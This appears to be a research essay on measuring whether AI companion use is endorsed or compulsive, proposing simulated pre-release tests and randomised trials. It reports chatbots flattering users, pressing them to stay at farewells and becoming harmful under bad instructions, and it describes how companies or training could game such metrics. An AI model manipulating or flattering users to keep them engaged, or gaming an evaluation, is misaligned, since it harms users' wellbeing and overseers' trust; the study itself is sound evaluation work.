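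Ines's answer could easily be wrong. The table shows what would happen if her true figures stayed the same but something distorted what she reported.

| Source of error | Actual time reported | Ideal time reported | Unendorsed share | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 120 minutes | 80 minutes | 33% | – |
| Guilt | 120 minutes | 50 minutes | 58% | Ask what she would want if nobody else could know |
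| A bad day | 240 minutes | 80 minutes | 67% | Ask on several days and average the answers |
| Naivety about her habits | 90 minutes | 80 minutes | 11% | Show her the app's record of her use |

Guilt may be a particular problem with companions. Namvarpour and colleagues found teenagers who feared that others would see them as morally lesser for using one, and some judged themselves that way too. A bad day can reduce the share of hours a user says were not worthwhile. If Ines answered on the evening of a funeral, she might say all four hours had been worthwhile.

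Showing Ines her records would correct her estimate of past use, but she might still wrongly expect to keep to 80 minutes next week and so see no reason to set a limit. Researchers could ask how much she expects to use the companion as well as how much she would ideally use it, then compare both answers with her actual use.

The word "ideally" can also lead people to imagine a different life. Walter might say that, ideally, he would talk to his daughter every morning and not to Replika at all. But she is at work then, and with his life as it is, he is happy with his ten minutes on Replika. The question should be how much people would use the companion if everything else in their lives stayed the same.

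Even an accurate share is only an average, and it counts minutes without measuring the harm they do. Ines could overrun by 40 minutes every evening or by nearly five hours every Saturday, and her weekly share would be the same. Denise, who can't settle without ChatGPT but approves of using it, would score zero because the measure doesn't detect dependence. A large share also doesn't prove compulsion if the person has barely thought about their answer. The evidence of compulsion would be much stronger if Ines gave the same answer on several calm days, set a limit of 80 minutes and kept overriding it.

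### Regret, a few days later

Researchers can also ask people after a single session whether they regret it. *What Social Media Use Do People Regret?* (2024) asked participants how much they agreed with the statement "I feel regret about this phone use session." They regretted viewing content that an algorithm had recommended more than content they had looked for. One participant almost never regretted calls or messages with people they knew. Chatting with a companion resembles those messages, but the companion is a program, so we can't assume that people will regret it as rarely.

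*Before You Scroll Again* (2026) describes earlier work in which most of the sessions people regretted began with a meaningful purpose and became partly mindless midway. That would fit Piotr, who opens the app to say goodnight. A researcher who asked him about the session as a whole might miss that he was glad of the first ten minutes.

The answer also depends on when researchers ask. If they ask Piotr the next morning, tiredness could make his whole evening seem like a mistake. A few days later he would probably judge it more fairly, though he might need a summary of the conversation to remember it. *What are you optimizing for?* (2021) proposes a similar method for recommender systems, in which people review a month of their own use and reflect on it before rating it.

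But a delay doesn't affect all regrets equally. *Before You Scroll Again* cites research showing that regret about things people did is mostly short-term, while regret about things they failed to do builds up over time. Piotr may have stopped minding one late night by Friday, but it might be years before Carol regrets neglecting her sister. No published study seems to have asked companion users about their sessions several days later.

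### Would users prefer that it did not exist?

People sometimes use a product only because everyone else does. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2024) tested this with more than 1,000 American college students. The researchers first asked users how much they would need to be paid to give up TikTok or Instagram for four weeks while everyone else kept using it. The average was $55 for TikTok and $47 for Instagram, which suggests that people value these apps. The researchers then asked about a plan to deactivate the accounts of all participating students at the same university, including the user's own. Users would pay an average of $24 for this to happen on TikTok and $6 on Instagram. The researchers said they would carry out the plan if they recruited two-thirds of the students, so the answers could have had real consequences.

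Users' most common reason for staying was fear of missing out. When the researchers repeated the test with navigation apps, where this fear should matter less, people wanted to keep the apps.

The results depend on how researchers ask. In *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026), about 60% of TikTok users would have paid something for the shared deactivation, but only 33% said they would prefer to live in a world without TikTok. Fewer than 60% of the students who began the surveys agreed to take part in the deactivation study, so those who did may not be typical.

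This test would be less useful for companions, because most people talk to them in private and few would miss a party invitation by deleting one. Someone who wished companions did not exist might be struggling to stop, but might also be worried about other people's children. Bursztyn and colleagues point out that people with perfect self-control can also be caught in such a trap. Piotr might want his app to exist but lock at midnight.

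It would be more informative to ask companion users how much they would pay for access and how much they would pay for a lock that limits their use. *PRISM-X* (2026) measured the value of access by asking people the most they would pay for a weekly subscription to each of four AI assistants, under rules that made an honest answer the best one. Allcott and colleagues' participants were willing to give up an average of $4.20 to keep their limits for three weeks. Hana would probably pay only for access, while Piotr might pay for both.

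### When the gap disappears

All these measures rely on the person's own standard, so they are likely to miss value capture. Suppose Carol wanted to talk to her companion for half an hour a day when she began, but now talks for two hours and is happy with that. Her unendorsed share is zero by her present standard and 75% by her old one. She would set no limit, regret nothing and pay nothing for a lock. A bonus might show that she had formed a habit, but people also form habits around things they value.

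Carol's old standard isn't automatically the right one. Before she began, she had little idea what a companion would be like, and she may have discovered that it was worth two hours. Kleinberg and colleagues' model doesn't allow for this kind of change, since it treats the deliberate self's preferences as fixed.

Asking people before they start using a companion would at least show that something had changed. Shi and colleagues call the choice between human and AI support path-dependent, because talking to an AI makes people more willing to choose one next time. Researchers would therefore need to ask very early and include people who don't plan to have a companion, since many come to confide in a chatbot they first used for something else.

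The questions should cover what people want from others as well as how many minutes they want to spend. Before any conversation, Shi and colleagues asked participants to rate humans and AI on emotional support, lack of judgement, confidentiality and advice. They separately asked how important each was. Repeating both sets of questions after six months could begin to separate learning from a change in values. If Carol had come to think that AI gave better advice, her beliefs about AI would have changed, whereas if good advice had stopped mattering to her, her values would have changed, though perhaps for a good reason.

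Another check is to ask again after a break, as in the trial where people gave up AI assistants for two weeks. Carol might spend more time with her sister and remember what she used to like about her. But two weeks may be too short, because habits can take more than a month to adjust. In Allcott and colleagues' experiment, about a fifth of the bonus's effect (12 of the 56 minutes) remained in the fourth to sixth weeks after the payments ended. If Carol still approved of her two hours after six weeks away, her approval would be more convincing, but the break might not have restored her old idea of friendship.

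### What researchers have tried with companion users

Nobody appears to have let companion users set their own limits, paid them to cut down, or asked them how many minutes they spend and how many they would ideally spend. Kirk and colleagues came closest with their profiles of liking and wanting, but these don't show whether anyone wished to use the chatbot less. Their trial gives some reason to trust what people report, because participants who chose to say goodbye to the chatbot had reported much more sadness about parting (65.6 on a 100-point scale) than those who did not (35.9).

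Guingrich and Graziano's follow-up resembles the bonus experiment, except that they had paid people to use Replika, whereas Allcott and colleagues paid people to cut down.

Some questionnaires come close to measuring the gap between actual and ideal use. The items in *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) include spending more time with a companion "than initially intended". This is useful, but an intention isn't the same as an ideal. Hana may intend to stay for one hour, write a very good chapter, and be glad she stayed for three. Muldoon and Mullally's question about using a companion "more than you would like" was better in this respect, but it also covered dependence.

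Elon University's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) shows that some people already have doubts about their use. It surveyed American adults who use AI for social, emotional or personal purposes, including entertainment. One in five had used AI to assess whether their use of it was healthy or dependent, and 24% said they would miss it a lot if they could no longer talk to it about personal matters. Neither figure shows whether people want to cut down. Chatbots may also have reassured those who asked, because they tend to agree with their users.

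An experiment like Allcott and colleagues' seems feasible with adults. Researchers could let companion users decide in the morning whether to lock the app that night, and pay a separate group to use it less for three weeks. They would have to track general-purpose chatbots as well as companion apps, because Piotr could obey his lock at midnight and continue the conversation in ChatGPT.

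## Could product evaluations measure endorsed and compulsive use?

Product evaluations could measure both kinds of use, but only if companies question the people who use their chatbots as well as testing the chatbots' replies. Most published tests examine only the replies, so they can show that a chatbot flatters people or pleads with them to stay, but not whether anyone wanted to leave. Developers' own standards refer to what is good for users and what users would approve of, so checking whether a chatbot meets them requires more than testing its replies.

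### What developers say they want

Anthropic's standard for reliance on Claude is close to the definition of endorsed use. Askell and Carlsmith write in *Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic uses to shape Claude's values in training, that acceptable forms of reliance are those "a person would endorse on reflection". Someone who asks for a piece of code, for example, may not want to learn how to write it. Reliance becomes a problem if the person has said they want to improve, or if Claude can reasonably infer that the reliance isn't in their interest. Askell and Carlsmith want Claude to be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is. People return to such a friend because the friend adds something to their lives, not because they feel compelled to.

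By this standard Hana's use is fine and Piotr's isn't. But a chatbot has only what users type and what the software stores, and Piotr may never have told his companion that he wanted to be asleep by midnight. Denise's case is harder. She approves of relying on a chatbot, so her reliance seems acceptable, but a model might infer from her panic during an outage that her reliance is bad for her. Askell and Carlsmith want Claude to support someone like her while showing that it cares about her having other support, and without imposing its own idea of what is good for her.

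OpenAI publishes a similar document, the *Model Spec* (2025). In October 2025 the company added a section on users' ties to other people, which neither users nor outside developers could override. Under the spec, a model may not engage in any relationship that undermines a user's "capacity or desire for meaningful human interactions". If someone mentions feeling lonely tonight, the model may offer to talk, but it shouldn't reply that it wishes it could be there to hold them. The word "desire" makes this rule broader than a ban on encouraging compulsive use, because it covers a user like Carol, who can still ring her sister but no longer wants to.

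OpenAI has since revised the document. In August 2026 it clarified which relational interactions are appropriate for teenagers, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026). A larger revision on 29 October reorganised the guidance around five values, including human agency and care, as Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026) reports. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI also says that it aims to benefit users, not to increase revenue or time on the site that does them no good. To keep to that aim, OpenAI would have to find out which time does people good, and it can't learn that from session length.

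Both companies acknowledge that their models don't always behave as these documents describe. This makes testing necessary and is a reason not to treat the documents as evidence of how the products behave.

### Tests that score replies

In October 2025 OpenAI said it would add emotional reliance to the standard safety tests for its models. It had retrained ChatGPT to detect when someone treats it as a main source of emotional support and to encourage contact with other people. Search Engine Journal reports that the update led to 65% to 80% fewer replies that fell short of the company's standards. In OpenAI's automated scoring of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about emotional reliance, 97% of the new model's replies met the company's guidelines, compared with 50% for the earlier version of GPT-5.

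This is a large improvement in what ChatGPT writes. But the company wrote the guidelines, chose the conversations and did the scoring, and it did not report what users did next. A user may ignore ChatGPT's suggestion to call a friend and keep typing for two hours.

Anthropic's published tests of well-being have focused more on crises. In December 2025, the company reported that Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately in 86% of its multi-turn test conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 56% for Opus 4.1. A chatbot could do very well on such a test even if people lose sleep because they keep using it.

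Several public benchmarks come closer to the subject. DarkBench (Kran and colleagues, 2025) uses 660 prompts to draw out six kinds of manipulative behaviour, including posing as a friend to keep users. At least one kind appeared in 48% of cases across 14 models, all of which are now old. INTIMA (Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite, 2025) uses 368 prompts based on Reddit posts about companionship. All four models tested encouraged a bond much more often than they set boundaries. HumanAgencyBench (Sturgeon and colleagues, 2025) includes a test of whether a model maintains social boundaries with its users.

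HumaneBench, from the group Building Humane Technology, covers 800 situations and is the most relevant benchmark for heavy use. Some of its simulated users show signs of unhealthy engagement, such as chatting for hours, and nearly all the models encouraged them to continue. When the group instructed the models to disregard people's well-being, about two-thirds became actively harmful. Companies that sell companions write their own instructions for the model, so a good score for the model alone is weak evidence of how the companion will behave.

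None of these benchmarks can distinguish Hana's use from Piotr's. If a user says they have been chatting for three hours and the model suggests another chapter, a benchmark must give that reply the same score for both of them, even though it is good for Hana and bad for Piotr.

### Tests of real conversations

*Who's in Charge?*, a study by researchers at Anthropic and the University of Toronto, uses real conversations instead of invented prompts. The researchers had language models classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude by whether they could distort the user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. They found severe potential for distortion in fewer than one in a thousand, with higher rates in conversations about relationships and lifestyle. Of all these tests, the study's value judgement category comes closest to measuring value capture, because it includes people who let Claude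 decide what is right or who is at fault. But the researchers classified single conversations, and a change like Carol's happens over a year and a half.

People rated these potentially distorting conversations higher than others. But they gave lower ratings than usual when they showed signs of having acted on Claude's judgement or sent a message it wrote for them. A thumbs-up straight after a reply therefore misses some of the regret people feel later.

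Nguyen and colleagues tried to detect overreliance in the Character.AI and Replika histories described earlier. They drew 14 behaviours from 44 published studies, had three to five people code each transcript, and tested whether three open models could find the same behaviours. At least one set-up met their criteria for 12 of the 14. Only 9.8% of users' messages contained any of the behaviours, and five transcripts accounted for 61% of those messages. The researchers recommend that companies respond to recurring patterns rather than single messages.

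If a company used these detectors, a much larger share of their flags would be wrong than in testing. Nguyen and colleagues tested each detector on one message with the behaviour for every four without it. For emotional dependence, the best detector scored 0.78 on F1, which combines the share of flags that are right and the share of real cases found. If both shares were 0.78, the detector would wrongly flag about 5.4% of the messages without the behaviour. In the full set of 12,726 messages, only 178, or one in 71, showed emotional dependence. At the same error rates, the detector would find about 140 of these and wrongly flag about 680 other messages, so only about 17% of its flags would be right.

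The true figure is probably better, because the researchers deliberately made the test hard by including many messages that showed other forms of overreliance. They also warn that their precision figures don't apply to ordinary use. Still, a company should not send Denise a warning based on a single flagged message.

### What a reply can't show

One of Nguyen and colleagues' cases shows how little we can learn from judging a reply by itself. A character called Lexa encouraged a woman who had been confiding in it to see a therapist. Most tests of emotional reliance would score this reply well. But the woman couldn't afford a therapist, and she replied that she was beginning to feel a lot of hatred towards herself. The researchers coded her response as harm connected to the conversation. That may be too harsh a judgment of the advice, which was reasonable, but a test that scored only the advice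 would have missed her distress.

An evaluation that grades each reply separately can also miss problems that come from repetition. OpenAI's example of a good answer to a lonely user expresses sympathy and offers to talk about whatever is on the person's mind. That would be a good answer on any particular night, but each reply would still pass if the user read it every night for a year and stopped calling anyone else.

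Compulsion also depends on facts that may never come up in a conversation, such as how often Piotr has deleted the app. Even a much better detector of compulsive return would miss people who never mention that they have tried to stop.

A fuller evaluation could therefore test the product's behaviour before release, then compare versions of it among people who have agreed to take part.

### Before release: a month of simulated evenings

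In De Freitas and colleagues' tests of farewells, a simulated user left after four exchanges. A pre-release test should run much longer, because a companion that accepts a goodbye on the first night may respond differently once it has a month of notes about the user. A language model could play a user who returns for 30 sessions. Testers would use the finished app, with its memory, characters, rewards and notifications, because testing the underlying model alone would miss Yusuf's streak and any messages the app sends while he is out.

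The simulated users should have different goals. One, modelled on Piotr, would tell the companion on the first night that he wants to talk for only ten minutes a night. On most nights he would say goodnight after ten minutes, and testers would count how often the companion tried to keep him talking and how often the app contacted him afterwards. On the other nights he would carry on talking, and testers would check whether the companion mentioned his limit.

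Another user, modelled on Hana, would say that she had the evening free and wanted to write. A companion that kept interrupting her story to suggest a break would serve her badly. If the test included no user like her, a company could pass it by making its chatbot curt.

Passing a few hundred farewells is weaker evidence than it sounds. If testers say goodbye n times in separate conversations and never get a manipulative reply, the true rate could still be as high as about

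3 / n,

which is the upper limit at 95% confidence. Flourish produced no manipulative replies in 200 conversations, so its true rate could have been 1.5%. Testers would need about 3,000 clean farewells to be confident that the rate was below 0.1%. Simulated conversations are cheap enough to make this practical, and even 0.1% would mean 1,000 manipulative replies for every million goodbyes.

The same method could check companies' claims about particular changes. In March 2026 OpenAI said that an update to GPT-5.3 Instant reduced "teaser-style phrasing", such as "You'll never believe…". An outside tester could run the same conversations with the old and new versions and count the teasers.

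The first stage can detect a companion that obstructs people who try to leave. But because simulated users don't need sleep and feel no urge to reopen the app, it can't show that real people will find it easy to leave a companion that behaves perfectly.

### After release: comparing versions

Companies already give different people different versions of a chatbot. On 29 October 2026, according to Releasebot, OpenAI made GPT-6's replies shorter and less flattering for users on its free and cheapest plans, but left the main model on its Plus and Pro plans unchanged. Comparing those groups would be a poor way to measure the effect of flattery, because paying users differ from other users in many other ways. If OpenAI had chosen at random which free users got the update first, and asked them the right questions, it could have learned whether less flattery made people more content with their use.

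In the second stage, researchers would assign each consenting adult one of two versions of the companion without telling them which. Before the trial, participants would report how much they used the companion, how much they would ideally use it, and what they wanted from friends. The trial should last about 12 weeks, and researchers should focus on the last four because the appeal of Kirk and colleagues' warm chatbot faded considerably within a month.

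The company would report its usual engagement metrics alongside three measures from users: the unendorsed share of their time, regret a few days after a session, and failed attempts to cut down. The table uses invented figures to show what the results might look like.

| Measure in the last four weeks | Current version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Average daily use | 40 minutes | 50 minutes |
| Average ideal daily use | 32 minutes | 35 minutes |
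| Unendorsed share | 20% | 30% |
| Sessions regretted a few days later | 10% | 14% |
| People who tried to cut down and failed | 6% | 8% |

If the company looked only at the first row, it would see use grow by 25% and release the new version. The second row shows that people wanted only three of the extra ten minutes. With both rows, the company could decide whether those three minutes are worth the seven that people didn't want.

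Trials could also show which trait causes a problem. Warmth and sycophancy rose together in Kirk and colleagues' chatbots. An OpenAI spokesperson said in Axios' *The risks of giving ChatGPT more personality* (2025) that the two come from different behaviours in the model and that the company can train and test them independently. If so, OpenAI could compare four versions: warm and flattering, warm and candid, cool and flattering, and cool and candid. If only the flattering versions raised the unendorsed share, the company could keep the warmth that Walter likes.

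### How many people would it take?

Kirk and colleagues' trial gives a rough idea of the size of effect to look for: a rise of 1 in 23, from a base of about 23%. Their dependency profile probably doesn't measure compulsion, but a better measure might change by a similar amount. To compare two percentages, researchers need about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

people in each group. Here p₁ and p₂ are the rates in the two groups. The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real.

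A rise of 1 in 23 is 4.35 percentage points, so p₁ is 0.23 and p₂ is 0.2735:

n = 7.85 × (0.1771 + 0.1987) / 0.00189 ≈ 1,560.

If the starting rate is 21%, approximately the rate with a cold chatbot, each group would need about 1,475 people. Either way, a company would need roughly 1,500 people per group, or 3,000 in all. Kirk and colleagues had about 800 people with warm versions and 800 with cold ones, which gives a two-sided test only about an even chance of detecting such an effect.

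The number of people needed rises quickly as the effect gets smaller. Detecting a rise of 1 in 46 would take about 6,100 people per group, and detecting the rise from 6% to 8% in the table would take about 2,550. Testing three outcomes also makes a false alarm more likely. Researchers could choose one main outcome in advance or use a stricter threshold for all three. The stricter threshold would raise the number needed per group from 1,560 to about 2,080.

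A test that measured unendorsed share would probably need fewer participants, because it would record how much of each person's use is unwanted, not just whether they have a problem. If the standard deviation between people were 30 percentage points, about 565 participants per group would be enough to detect a five-point difference. Nobody has measured this variation among companion users, so a company would have to run a small pilot first.

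These numbers are large for a university but small for a popular app. If 3.1% of an app's 100,000 monthly users agreed to take part, it would have the 3,120 people it needed. China already requires a safety assessment from companion services of that size. Paying each participant $50 would cost $156,000, a small expense for OpenAI but possibly a serious one for a new company. Smaller companies could run only the first stage, or share a trial if their apps use the same underlying model.

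### Gaming the numbers

Once a company has to report a measure, its staff have a reason to improve the number however they can. They could train the model on the farewells that testers use, so that it responds politely to those but still presses users to stay when they say goodbye in other words. Testers can make this harder by keeping their scripts secret and writing new ones for each release.

The user measures can be manipulated more subtly. A company can reduce the gap between actual and ideal use by helping Piotr to stop after ten minutes, or by persuading him that he wants to stay for an hour. A companion might persuade him by telling him every night that he works hard and deserves this time. If the company trained its model to lower the unendorsed share, the model could learn to make such remarks without anyone planning it, just as training on approval leads to flattery.

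Companies should therefore use unendorsed share to check their products, not as a training target. The survey should come from outside the app so that the companion can't mention it or influence users' moods when they answer. Even then, a company could treat a low unendorsed share as proof that its users are well, which would be application capture by a better metric. Long interviews with a few dozen participants each year would help show whether the company was still interpreting the number correctly.

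### People who leave

Missing participants could distort the result more than a small sample would. Suppose 10% of each group went missing, and 23% of those who remained in each group had lost control of their use. If none of the missing participants in one group had lost control and all of those in the other had, the true rates would be 20.7% and 30.7%. This is an extreme case, but the ten-point difference is more than twice the effect the trial was meant to find.

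People may also leave the app for opposite reasons. Piotr might delete it because the new version had made his nights worse, or because it had helped him decide to stop. If researchers analysed only those who stayed, a version that drove its most troubled users away would look safer than it was. Researchers should analyse everyone they assigned, including those who left, keep an email address or phone number for reaching them outside the app, and pay people for the final survey whether or not they still use the companion.

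The final survey should also ask about other chatbots, since people who leave one app may carry on in another.

### Privacy and minors

The second stage doesn't require researchers to read people's private chats, a requirement that would be hard to justify. Researchers need only the length of sessions, the assigned version and the survey answers. If they want to ask about regret after a particular session, the app could show the participant a summary that the researchers never see. When transcripts are necessary, researchers can limit who can read them. Nguyen and colleagues ran open models on their own computers so they didn't have to send the conversations to an AI company.

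Adults can consent to try a version that might be harder to put down, provided the researchers explain this and stop the trial early if it clearly goes badly. Researchers shouldn't assign teenagers to such a version. They could still compare the current product with one designed to be easier to leave, so that nobody was worse off than before. But parents would normally have to agree, and some teenagers hide their companions from their parents, so those who took part would probably be the ones with the least to hide.

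The first stage has no such problem, because testers can pretend to be 15. It could also cover many of the features that New York bans for minors. It would remain uncertain whether a version that passed was good for real teenagers, and results from adults may not apply to them.

### When the user's standard has moved

The three user measures miss Carol, who is content with her use. But a randomised trial could detect changes like hers by comparing users with a group who were similar at the start and used something else.

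Suppose people in both groups wanted 30 minutes a day before the trial. After 12 weeks, those with the current version want 35 minutes and those with the new one want 60. All of them may be satisfied, but the new version has changed what people want. Researchers should therefore report the unendorsed share twice, once by people's present standard and once by the standard they gave at the start. They could do the same with the questions about friends. If honesty became less important to people in only one group, that group's version would be the likely cause.

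This would show that a product had changed people's values, but not that the change was bad. Researchers could use the result to decide whom to interview and which version to ask them about. Twelve weeks may also be too short, since Carol changed over a year and a half. A company could keep a small group on an older version for longer, but it would have to maintain that version.

To detect dependence like Denise's, researchers could add a question about how people felt during the app's last outage. They should report distress separately from failed attempts to cut down, because the dependence scales make the mistake of combining the two.

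### Who could run it?

Only the company can randomly assign versions within its own app and record exactly how long people use them. It also has the most to lose, because acting on a finding that most of the growth from a new version was unwanted would cost it money. OpenAI released its flattering GPT-4o update even though some of its testers had doubts. A company could make such a finding harder to ignore by registering the trial in advance and stating what result would delay a release. It might lose less than it fears, since Acland and Chow found that players who could limit their sessions kept playing the game for more weeks.

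Evaluations need an independent auditor as well as outside advisers. OpenAI's Expert Council on Well-Being and AI, set up in October 2025 to help define healthy interactions with AI, can recommend good measures, but an auditor would also need the power to see unfavourable results. The auditor should hold the random assignments, send the surveys and publish the findings, while the company supplies the usage records. California's new law already provides for independent audits of risks to children, and regulators could ask for a similar arrangement in trials with adults. A public body with its own researchers, such as the UK AI Security Institute, could run the first stage without any company's help.

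University researchers could also run a modest version of the second stage themselves. In January 2026 OpenAI said users could adjust ChatGPT's warmth in its settings. Researchers could recruit people who confide in ChatGPT, randomly ask half of them to turn the warmth down, and follow both groups for three months. Participants would know which setting they had, and some would change it back. The researchers would learn something from those changes too, particularly if they asked the people who made them whether they were glad they did.
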